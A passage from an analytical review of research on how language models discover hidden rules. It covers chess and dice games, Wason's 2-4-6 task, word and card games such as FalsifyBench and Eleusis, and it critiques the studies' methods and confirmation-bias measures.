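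They also claim to prove that the expected error always falls up to some ideal number of steps and then rises. Their own formula for the simplest case contradicts this. If every step has the same weight and aim, and $\rho = 1-\gamma\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, the expected squared error after $N$ steps is

$$E(N) = C + (b_0 - C)\,\rho^{2N}, \qquad C = \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $b_0$ is the squared error of the first guess and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the random error. This expression moves steadily from $b_0$ towards $C$ and never turns back. The proof goes wrong by assuming that the accumulated random error grows without limit, when each step also shrinks the errors left over from earlier ones.

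Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and both $\alpha$ and $\sigma^2$ are 1, so $C$ is about 0.33. An initial error of 4 falls to 1.25 and then 0.56, while an initial error of 0.1 rises to 0.28 and then 0.32. In this simple case, well-aimed but noisy reasoning improves a poor first guess and worsens a good one.

Jin and colleagues sorted three reasoning models' failures in each game by cause, and their results suggest that reasoning length was rarely the main problem. Wrong answers to sub-questions accounted for 79–95% of failures, badly chosen sub-questions for 3–14%, and stopping at the wrong point for 1–8%.

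The most common mistake, termed "math overuse", accounted for 40–61% of failures. One example is treating card suits as numbers. The term is odd for the dice games, because all four invented dice rules involve numbers: a prime total, three prime dice, alternating odd and even dice, and a pair with a third die that differs by one. A learner needs arithmetic to find these rules, so the difficulty must often have been choosing the right calculation.

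### Remedies that keep the reasoning

Jin and colleagues tried a remedy for each source of error. They used a template to instruct the models to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and then check the rules against new cases. Worked examples steered the models away from needless arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) kept their reasoning short.

Combining all three remedies usually worked best, although a single remedy sometimes did better. Accuracy on the first three invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%. With all three remedies, the reasoning models also beat the models without reasoning training in most games. The worked examples may have hinted at what kind of rule to look for, which could help any model. Still, the gains came from organising the reasoning, so the study doesn't support removing reasoning altogether.

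### Where reasoning models do better

In *InductionBench*, by contrast, the two models trained to reason step by step, o1-mini and o3-mini, found far more of the rules than the others, even though all the models were prompted to reason that way. With logarithmic weights, compatibility was 0.87% for Llama-3.3-70B and 8.63% for a version that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model. The two are the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Thinking mode also helps models find the rule in the 2-4-6 task, where they get feedback after every test.

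Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing one model with its thinking mode on and off. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a transformation of DNA strings, such as reversal, from five examples. It scored 27.2% without thinking and 3.2% with it. The model often reached its output limit before it had finished thinking, so the lower score may not mean that reasoning hurts. Marking each of the 100 items right or wrong would have given whole percentages, so the scoring apparently gave credit for single letters. DNA has four letters, so random ones would match about 25% of the time, and Qwen3-8B may not have found the rule in either mode.

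They also asked models to state a rule before answering, which lowered the average score of each of the three main models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in thinking mode throughout, fell from 43.8% to 38.7%. More than half of its drop came from predicting chemical reactions, where it fell from 54% to 35%. Five examples are hardly enough to learn the rules of chemistry, so the model has to rely on what it already knows, and a rule based on those five may mislead it. But when the genetic code was made up, so that models couldn't rely on memory, Gemini recovered 32% of it, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

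### Checking, memory and model generation

The two sets of results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when a learner can check its ideas. In *InductionBench*, hundreds of examples can show that a rule is wrong, and the prompt specifies the correct rule's form. Three moves of a chess piece are consistent with many rules, so a longer search may turn up more rules that fit the moves without bringing the learner closer to the intended one. Nobody has isolated the effect of being able to check ideas. A simple test would be to give the models in Jin and colleagues' games 30 moves per piece instead of three.

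In ARC-AGI-3, the game responds to every move, so a player can find out that its idea is wrong. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, but much better with a lot. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. Preserving earlier work between moves therefore mattered more than thinking longer about each one. Astra may have done worse at low effort because it did some of its thinking in hidden reasoning, which the standard harness doesn't keep, and so wrote less in its notes. The "none" setting still leaves some step-by-step work, because the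 model plays one move at a time and sees the result.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed old material.

The newest model Jin and colleagues tested was o3, which scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, while later reasoning models have passed 90%. A 2026 model might get quite different results on their games, but ARC scores aren't enough to tell, because ARC puzzles come with examples chosen so that the rule can be found.

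### Rules that 2026 models still miss

The benchmark *Hero's Journey* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, June 2026) shows which kinds of rules are difficult for language models. The model plays a text adventure in which it must defeat a guardian. Stories from earlier adventurers show which weapon worked against which guardian, but four other stories mixed in with them follow no pattern.

In a shortened example, a ranger prophet requires a weapon of size 4, a ranger berserker requires size 3, and a merchant prophet also requires size 3. If class and role each contribute a fixed amount, a merchant berserker requires $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$. This is the intended answer, and the full set of stories contains enough information to work out all such sums. But a learner who doesn't assume that these amounts add could also defend the rule "size 4 for ranger prophets and 3 for everyone else".

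There are four forms of rule:

- In an additive rule, class and role each add to the size.
- In a compositional rule, class determines the size and role determines the colour.
- In a conditional rule, class determines what role controls. For rangers and merchants, role sets the size, and the weapon is always crimson. For captains and minstrels, role sets the colour, and the weapon is always long.
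- In an override rule, class determines the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.

Each form also has a procedural version. Instead of identifying a weapon, the model has to identify an extra step, such as drinking a potion, and work out whether it comes before or after buying the weapon.

The main score multiplies the success rate by an efficiency between 0 and 1. If there are $n$ options and the model succeeds on try $t$, the efficiency is $(n/t-1)/(n-1)$. A player who tries the options in random order always succeeds eventually and scores $(1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n)/(n-1)$ on average. The last column gives this baseline, which Zheng and colleagues don't report.

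| Type of rule | GPT-5.4-mini | Best of six models | People | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: additive | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Weapon: compositional | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Weapon: conditional | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Weapon: override | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Procedure: additive | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Procedure: compositional | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
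| Procedure: conditional | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Procedure: override | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The best models beat people on three of the four weapon rules. All six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38 on the conditional rule, roughly what random ordering would give. When Zheng and colleagues asked for the conditional weapon rule in words, four of the models scored 0 out of 1 and the best scored 0.20, compared with 0.64 for people. No model scored above 0.03 on the conditional procedure, while people scored 0.57.

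On compositional and conditional procedures, every model did worse than random order. Failing to find the rule can't fully explain this, so the models must also have repeated mistakes or failed to carry out a plan. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the right procedure, its accuracy was 0.27 higher than its score for playing the game.

Methods that make a model propose and revise rules helped on the weapon tasks. One of them, IDEA, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the conditional weapon rule from 0.35 to 0.50. No method reliably helped on the procedure tasks. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions but isn't designed for induction, gave no reliable benefit overall.

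These failures don't show the limit of what 2026 models can do. Zheng and colleagues tested smaller or cheaper models such as GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, and limited each reply to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for comparing eight stories step by step. The human scores come from only seven people, who each tried one version of each task. Running a model like GPT-6 Astra without that token limit would show whether the conditional rules are still hard when a model has room to reason.

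## Choosing which number triples to test: the Wason 2-4-6 task

In Wason's 2-4-6 task, the learner chooses which examples to test, whereas in most of the tasks so far, researchers chose the examples and the model only had to make sense of them. A model can therefore fail because it draws the wrong conclusion from the answers, or because it never asks about a triple that would have exposed its mistake. Language models fail in both ways, and it isn't clear how many of the failures come from confirmation bias.

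### Fifty rules and thirty tests

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers, ranging from $x < y < z$ to $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$. A model could test up to 30 triples and then had one guess at the rule, written as a short Python function. Unlike Wason's students, the models got no starting triple.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, identifying 14 of the 50 rules (28%), followed by o1-mini with 13 and o1-preview with 12. Another ten of Claude's guesses were nearly right, usually failing on edge cases such as ties. Some models wasted many of their tests. DeepSeek-V2.5, for example, used about 27 tests per rule, about ten of which repeated a triple it had already tried.

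Banatt and colleagues also gave models the triples that another model had tested, together with the answers, and asked for the rule straight away. Using the tests chosen by a version of GPT-4o, o1-mini found 19 rules, whereas GPT-4o itself had found only 11. With its own tests, o1-mini had found 13, so it was better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it.

One of o1-preview's failures resembles those of Wason's students. The hidden rule was $x \ge y \ge z$. After 1, 1, 1 got a "yes", o1-preview tested four more triples of equal numbers, which also got a "yes". It then answered that all three numbers must be equal, although it had 21 tests left.

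Banatt and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but o1-preview did make negative tests. It tried 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, which don't fit its guess of "all equal", and both got a "no". Neither triple decreases at any point. Testing 3, 2, 1 would have refuted the guess, but only one of the six orderings of three different numbers is descending, so a learner can look for counterexamples and still miss them.

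### How Jhaveri and colleagues set up the task

In 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues published a larger experiment that measures how models choose their tests. They used eight models, the newest from 2025. They ran three of these both with and without thinking mode and counted each version separately, for a total of eleven.

They first had a language model write ten groups of four rules about whole numbers from −99 to 100. They then replaced one rule in each group with a rule that people had often named in Bigelow and Piantadosi's number-game data, such as "all prime". Some triples had to fit all four rules in a group.

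| Group used for testing | Example of a starting triple |
|---|---|
| All end in 1; last number is the smallest; all negative; descending | −61, −71, −91 |
| All odd; middle number is the largest; mixed signs; at least one multiple of 3 | −9, 55, −71 |
| All prime; never increasing; all positive; at least one prime | 97, 67, 37 |
| All cubes; exactly two odd; decreasing gaps; at least one odd | −27, 8, 27 |

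For each of these four groups, Jhaveri and colleagues drew five starting triples at random from those that fit all four of the group's rules. They used each triple in four episodes, hiding a different rule each time, for 80 episodes in total. They kept the other six groups for training and validation.

In each episode, the model sees the starting triple and guesses the rule. It then tests a triple, gets a "yes" or "no", and guesses again. This continues for 45 tests, and the model is never told whether a guess was right. The episode counts as a success if any guess matches the hidden rule, even if the model later replaces it.

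A language model judged whether each guess matched the hidden rule. Another turned each guess into a Python function, which showed whether the next triple fitted the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 decisions of each kind by hand and agreed with at least 98.5% of them.

### One episode played two ways

Suppose the hidden rule is "all positive", the starting triple is 97, 67, 37, and the model guesses "prime numbers in descending order". It might then continue like this:

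| Current guess | Test | Answer | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending primes | 37, 67, 97 | Yes | Negative |
| All prime | 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Negative |
| Any whole numbers | −8, 10, 12 | No | Positive |
| All positive | | | |

The two negative tests show that the first two guesses are too narrow. A positive test then shows that the third guess is too broad. The fourth guess is correct.

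If the model instead tests 89, 53, 11 and then 43, 31, 7, both triples get a "yes". If it tests only descending positive primes, none of the 45 tests will contradict its guess.

To measure this difference, Jhaveri and colleagues adapt Wason's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, which they call I:C. If $I_e$ and $C_e$ are the numbers of negative and positive tests in episode $e$, up to the first correct guess, then

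$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

They treat a low ratio as a sign of confirmation bias. If the two episodes above were the whole experiment, the ratio would be $2/(1+45)$, or about 0.04, even though one episode had twice as many negative tests as positive ones. Each unsolved episode contributes 45 tests, while a solved one often contributes only a few, so the unsolved episodes largely determine the ratio.

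### Results by model

With only the basic instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Found the rule | Right on first guess | Negative-to-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
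| **With thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model made more positive tests than negative ones. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, about one test in eight was negative.

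Some of the successes did not depend on testing. GPT-4o made all of its correct guesses before its first test, and the 45 tests per episode never led it to a rule it had initially missed. Each starting triple appears with four different hidden rules, so a first guess made with no other information will be right at most 25% of the time on average. Qwen3-32B without thinking came close to that rate.

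### Thinking raised success but not the ratio

Thinking mode improved all three Qwen3 models but also made their tests more one-sided. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The improvement contrasts with the results on the hidden rules of chess and card games, where step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy.

The benefit of thinking was larger than these success rates suggest. Qwen3-32B gained about 26 percentage points between its first guess and the end of the episode with thinking, compared with about 10 without it, even though a much smaller share of its tests were negative with thinking.

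Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains from thinking don't come from reduced confirmation bias. Thinking may instead help a model notice what the accepted triples have in common or think of a rule it hadn't considered. The standard models had little opportunity to do either, because most wrote about 7 to 14 tokens per turn, enough for only a guess or a triple. The thinking models typically wrote 1,000 or more.

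The higher ratios without thinking may also be partly accidental. A test counts as negative whenever the triple doesn't fit the stated guess, even if the mismatch is a mistake. For example, one model guessed "all numbers are prime" and then tested 2, 4, 35. This may have been a deliberate search for a counterexample or a hasty error, since 4 and 35 aren't prime. If thinking reduces such errors, it will lower the ratio even when the model's strategy stays the same.

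Even so, models and prompts with higher ratios tended to have higher success rates. Jhaveri and colleagues found this correlation both in models with thinking and in models without it. They take it as evidence that reducing bias would help, but more capable models may be better at both choosing tests and finding rules. The ratio is a poor predictor of an individual model's success. With thinking, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had almost the same ratio, but the larger model succeeded about twice as often.

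In most cases, the ratio was also higher in solved episodes than in unsolved ones (0.85 versus 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). But this doesn't show which caused which. A model stuck on a wrong guess may keep making positive tests because it can't generate an alternative.

Jhaveri and colleagues also ran a version that separates testing from thinking of rules. They gave the Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules that fitted the starting triple, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests and five guesses. One prompt encouraging negative tests roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. Success stayed at 79% for Qwen3-14B and rose only from 77% to 79% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B gained more, from 69% to 78%.

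In this version, success still correlated with the ratio across models, prompts and starting triples, but only moderately (0.34). Jhaveri and colleagues think the prompt made little difference because the task was too easy. If one correct guess was enough, as in the main experiment, a model that ignored the answers and named five different rules would succeed in 5 of 12 episodes (42%).

If the rules on a list are equally likely, the best test is a triple that about half of them accept, because either answer then eliminates about half the list. This can be a positive or negative test of the model's current guess. Four such tests would be enough to narrow 12 rules to one.

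### Are the positive tests a mistake?

Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too, since a positive test can refute a guess that is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but say they follow Wason's design because their hidden rules are generally broad.

Only three of the 16 test rules accept clearly more than half of all triples in the range: "at least one odd" (88%), "mixed signs" (75%) and "at least one multiple of 3" (71%). "Descending" accepts about 16%, "all negative" 12% and "all prime" 0.2%. If a guess covers about as many triples as the rule, Klayman and Ha's formula would favour positive tests for most of these rules.

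The reply is stronger if "broad" means broader than the model's guess. A starting triple fits four rules, so it has several noticeable features, and a guess that combines two of them will often be too narrow. For example, −61, −71, −91 suggests "descending numbers that end in 1". If the hidden rule is "descending", "all end in 1" or "last number is the smallest", this guess is too narrow and only a negative test can refute it.

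But if the hidden rule is "all negative", the positive test 91, 71, 61 gets a "no" and refutes the guess. The same guess from the same starting triple therefore calls for different tests depending on the hidden rule, and the model can't determine in advance which rule applies. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using games in which the true rule is broader than the one the examples suggest.

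Jhaveri and colleagues could have measured this more directly. They had a program for each guess and each hidden rule, so they could have counted how often the two programs disagreed on a test. Any such disagreement refutes the guess, whether the test is positive or negative.

The ratio is also accurate only if the model's stated guess is its current hypothesis. When Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-8B state its guess again from the same point in an episode, the new guess agreed with the original 82% of the time. A test can therefore be positive for the stated rule but negative for another rule the model might have stated.

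### Two prompts taken from studies of people

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's task. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of an example and tests a triple with the opposite feature. If the example is descending, the model might test an ascending triple, and a "yes" suggests that the direction doesn't matter.

The idea comes from Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*. They randomly assigned 120 people to do Wason's standard task with or without a short training session first. The training used shapes to avoid revealing any features of the numbers. For instance, if all the shapes had straight sides, people learned to try shapes with curved sides. The trained group found the rule more often and sooner.

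In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025), Branchini, Bianchi and Burro added a group that listed the features of the starting triple but not their opposites. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate, and testing more triples did not explain the improvement.

The other instruction, Dual-Goal, asks the learner to find two rules, one for triples labelled DAX and one for triples labelled MED. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, report that it raises people's success from about 20% to over 60%. It worked just as well when they replaced DAX and MED with "fits" and "does not fit", so the benefit seems to come from looking for two rules rather than from the labels. People did better largely because they were more likely to try at least one descending triple, which o1-preview failed to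 do.

### Which models the prompts helped

Jhaveri and colleagues say in their abstract that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. These figures match the average for the six thinking models, with the two prompts combined. The individual results for the five models without thinking average to different figures.

| Instruction | With thinking: success | With thinking: ratio | Without thinking: success | Without thinking: ratio |
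|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Over all eleven settings, the average rose only from 32% to 39%. Dual-Goal helped every thinking model but cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10% when thinking was off. In that case, all the correct guesses came before the first test. Neither prompt significantly changed the ratio for models without thinking.

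A model can follow the Dual-Goal format without benefiting from it. In a sample episode, the model guesses "all three numbers are even" for DAX and "all three numbers are not even" for MED, which just negates the first guess. People, by contrast, seem to treat MED as a separate rule.

Even among the thinking models, success and the ratio didn't always rise together. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% with almost no change in the model's ratio. Dual-Goal raised success by about as much but more than doubled the model's ratio, to 0.81. The Think-in-Opposites prompt also tells the model to test triples that contradict its current idea, so some increase in the ratio only shows that the model followed instructions.

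Another possible reason for the gains is that the prompts made most thinking models write more. With Dual-Goal, Qwen3-8B's output roughly doubled, from about 1,090 to 2,140 tokens per turn. Length can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still did better.

The two prompts helped with different rules. The table gives the average success of the six thinking models for each type.

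| Type of rule | Basic | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, such as "descending" | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Sign, such as "all negative" | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Number properties, such as "all prime" | 65% | 71% | 57% |

These figures imply totals four or five points below the overall results. Jhaveri and colleagues don't explain this gap, but it is much smaller than the differences between types. Dual-Goal had by far its greatest effect on rules about signs, perhaps because having to describe the rejected triples draws a model's attention to a minus sign it would otherwise overlook.

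Rules about number properties were the easiest type with the basic instructions. They include the narrowest rules, such as "all cubes" and "all prime", for which a guess is less likely to be too narrow. This fits Klayman and Ha's analysis, although three cubes in a row may just be easier to recognize.

### Training models on the prompted behaviour

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to train models to keep the improvement without the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They recorded the tests that models chose with that prompt and the reasoning before each test, and trained Qwen3 models to produce the same output from the basic prompt. The training data covered 1,600 episodes with 45 tests each, or 72,000 examples. It included unsolved episodes and used different rules from the final evaluation.

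To see whether the training carried over, they used the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. A machine turns on depending on which of four or eight objects are placed on it, and the objects that matter are called "blickets". With two blickets, the machine may need both, at least one or exactly one. The model tests combinations of objects and has to name the blickets and the rule.

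| Model, in thinking mode with the basic prompt | Triples: success | Triples: ratio | Blickets: success | Blickets: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 21% | 0.15 | 32% | 0.44 |
| Trained on its own Think-in-Opposites output | 35% | 0.31 | 34% | 0.48 |
| Trained on Qwen3-32B's basic output | 44% | 0.22 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Trained on Qwen3-32B's Think-in-Opposites output | 59% | 0.38 | 38% | 0.51 |
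| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 41% | 0.14 | 57% | 0.54 |
| Trained on its own Think-in-Opposites output | 64% | 0.33 | 77% | 0.88 |

On number triples, Qwen3-32B was about as successful after training on its own prompted output as it was with the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved most when trained on the larger model's prompted output. It also did much better after training on the larger model's basic output, which contained no instruction to look for opposites. In that case its ratio rose only slightly, and the rise wasn't statistically significant. The examples include the larger model's reasoning, so Qwen3-8B may have learned to interpret answers as well as to choose tests.

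The training carried over to the Blicket test only for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's increases were small enough to be due to chance, whichever output it had learned from. Without the training, Qwen3-32B did even better, at 86%, when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test.

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. After training on its own prompted output, Qwen3-8B improved from 33% to 60% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set called BeyondAIME. Both gains were narrowly statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's gains were smaller and could be due to chance.

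They see an analogy between repeating a failed solution and holding on to a wrong rule. But in the mathematics task the model doesn't choose a test, because it learns that its answer is wrong without having to look for evidence. They also didn't report a comparison with a model trained on its own basic output, so the gain could come from practice with long, multi-turn reasoning and not from learning to look for counterexamples.

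The gains also varied oddly with model size. Qwen3-8B improved significantly in mathematics but not on blickets, and Qwen3-32B did the reverse. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room to improve in mathematics, but that doesn't explain why the smaller one gained so little on blickets.

### How the models compare with Wason's students

Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate of 73% is almost the same as that of Wason's students, 21 of whom (72%) eventually found the rule. The similarity means little because the two tasks differ in several ways:

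| | Wason's students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules | One | Sixteen |
| Starting triple | Chosen to mislead | Drawn at random from triples that fit four rules |
| When to guess | When highly confident | Before the first test and after every answer |
| Told whether a guess is wrong | Yes | No |
| Limit | 45 minutes | 45 tests |

The students started with a harder triple but were told when their rule was wrong, which gave them a reason to look for another. The models had far more tests and guesses than most students used. First guesses aren't comparable either, because the students had tested several triples before announcing a rule and the models had tested none.

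With the basic instructions, most models' ratios fall between the average for students who were wrong at first (0.24) and the average for those who were right at once (1.79), and are much closer to 0.24. But Wason compared each triple with all the reasons a student had written down so far, while Jhaveri and colleagues compare it only with the latest guess. A model that changes its guess to fit each new answer can keep making positive tests while considering many different rules.

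A fair comparison would need people to play the same 80 episodes under the same conditions. It would show whether people also make mostly positive tests when they must state a new guess after every answer.

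## Discovering rules about words, cards and block scenes

Wason's 2-4-6 task is very likely in language models' training data, so a model could recall the answer without having to discover it. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 use less familiar games, in which the player tests words, playing cards or small scenes of coloured blocks.

### Narrow examples of a broad rule

FalsifyBench (Bertolazzi and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's task with words. One game starts with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" (a bat, a bird and a small primate). The hidden rule is "animal", but the three examples all come from the narrower category "vertebrate".

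If the rule is "animals", a player who guesses "vertebrates" is in the same position as Wason's students. The guess is too narrow, so a positive test such as cat, trout and eagle can't refute it. The negative test beetle, snail and octopus gets a "yes", which does refute it. But the negative test pebble, spoon and cloud doesn't help, because it gets a "no", which fits both "vertebrates" and "animals". To refute its guess, the player has to test something outside the guess but inside the rule.

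Bertolazzi and colleagues built 100 such games from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The hidden rules are "animal", "artifact", "body part", "food" and "plant". On each turn, the player either tests three items and states its current guess and reasons, or announces a rule. A test gets a "yes" only if all three items fit the hidden rule. The game ends when the player announces the right rule or has used 20 turns.

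Of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games (75%), followed by GPT-OSS-120B (68%). The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B (21%) and GPT-5-Nano (12%), did worse than every model without reasoning training, so reasoning training alone wasn't enough to do well.

Models that made more positive tests tended to win less often, with a rank correlation of −0.779 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Positive tests made up 66–82% of the tests by models without reasoning training, but only 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. In the number-triple experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues, by contrast, every model made mostly positive tests. The measures also differ, because tests in FalsifyBench are classified by what the player apparently intended, not by whether the items actually fit its guess.

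To compare single games as well as models, Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 games:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = 1.955 - 4.148\,b - 0.123\,e + u$$

Here $b$ is the share of positive tests in the game, $e$ is 1 if a human check found an error in the answers the player received, and $u$ adjusts for how good the model is in general. For an average model with no detected errors, the formula gives a 71% chance of winning if a quarter of the tests are positive and 24% if three quarters are.

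Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the main driver of success, but as with the number triples, being stuck on a wrong guess may lead to positive tests rather than the reverse.

### Models that judge their own games

Each model also answered the tests in its own games, in separate calls that included the hidden rule but not the earlier turns. A model that misclassifies a sponge as a plant would therefore give itself false evidence.

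A human annotator checked one test answer and one verdict on an announced rule from each game for errors. Most models' answers were right 85–95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B's verdicts to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat. In the regression, detected errors had no clear effect on winning.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the annotator saw only one test per game. If one answer in ten is wrong, 57% of games with eight tests contain at least one wrong answer, but checking a single test per game would reveal an error in only 10% of games. Most games with false evidence would then count as error-free, which biases the estimated effect towards zero.

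GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5 were about equally good judges, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.81, but GPT-5-Nano won 12% of its games and GLM-5 won 58%. Poor judging therefore can't explain the difference in their win rates.

The models also decided whether each of their own tests was positive or negative, and the human check didn't cover those decisions.

### How the games were lost

Bertolazzi and colleagues then had GPT-5-Mini compare the player's guess with the hidden rule at every test. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the guess was too narrow in more than half of these turns, as the task was designed to produce. GPT-5.2-Chat's guesses more often overlapped partly with the rule.

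The share of tests that refuted the model's current guess ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. This share had a correlation of −0.937 with positive testing, but much of that correlation follows from the design, since a positive test can't refute a guess that is too narrow.

Players in lost games more often held guesses that overlapped only partly with the rule, as "metal things" does with "artifacts". For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a guess was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. Many players also guessed rules about spelling or sound, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this kind in 92% of its lost games, and GLM-5 did so in 98%. But a lost game lasts 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took fewer than six on average, so lost games offer far more opportunities for such a guess.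 These guesses may be a sign that the player is already stuck.

For example, GPT-5.2-Chat lost a game in which the rule was "artifact" and the examples were relay, primary coil and solenoid. It soon learned that gears and pulleys fit but happiness and freedom don't, and gave "tangible physical objects" as the rule. When that was wrong, it switched to counting syllables.

Later the model found that "chair", "car" and "computer" fit, and announced that the words must contain the letter "o", although "chair" and "car" don't. It also announced "countable nouns" after finding that "cat", "dog" and "bird" didn't fit. "Man-made objects" would have fitted every answer in the game, but the model never announced that rule.

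The model had good evidence but didn't find the simple rule that explained it. Confirmation bias was not the main problem, since nine of the model's 14 tests were negative. "Artifact" was by far the hardest of the five rules, and most models won at most 30% of the games that used it.

### Deciding when to announce a rule

A wrong announcement in FalsifyBench uses up only a turn, and Llama-4-Maverick made about seven announcements per game. In the card game Eleusis, which Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s to imitate scientific discovery, a player loses points for wrong announcements. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) adapted Eleusis for one player and tested 12 models on it.

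The player holds 12 cards and plays one per turn. If the card fits the hidden rule, it joins a line on the table; otherwise it goes to one side. The rule can depend on earlier cards. If colours must alternate, the jack of hearts can follow the five of spades, but the ten of clubs can't. The player can only test cards it holds, so the ideal test may not be available.

Every model played 26 rules three times each, with up to 30 turns per round. On each turn, it stated its current rule and its confidence from 0 to 10, and decided whether to announce the rule. The score for a round is

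$$\text{score} = (31 - \text{turns taken}) - 2 \times \text{wrong announcements}$$

A player who finds the rule on turn 10 after one wrong announcement gets 19 points.

Suppose the player thinks its current rule has a probability $p$ of being right. Announcing the rule now instead of one turn later saves a point if the rule is right and loses two if it is wrong. Announcing now is worthwhile on average if $p > 2(1-p)$, or $p$ is above two thirds. This calculation leaves out what the player might learn from another card.

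Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the lowest, between 11 and 12. Louapre also rescored the same games as if the models had announced every rule they stated, with no penalty for wrong ones, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's average to 20.5. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, over four points each, but for opposite reasons. GPT-5.2 made only 0.28 wrong announcements per round but waited an average of 3.5 turns to announce the right rule after finding it. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced too many wrong rules.

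Louapre combines the two kinds of loss in a boldness index, which is twice the number of wrong announcements minus the number of turns of delay. For GPT-5.2, the index is $2 \times 0.28 - 3.5$, or about −2.9. He treats zero as a good balance, but a model that lost four points to wrong announcements and four to delay would also get zero. Delay isn't always a mistake, either, because a player who has just thought of the right rule doesn't know that it is right, and it may be sensible to play another card first.

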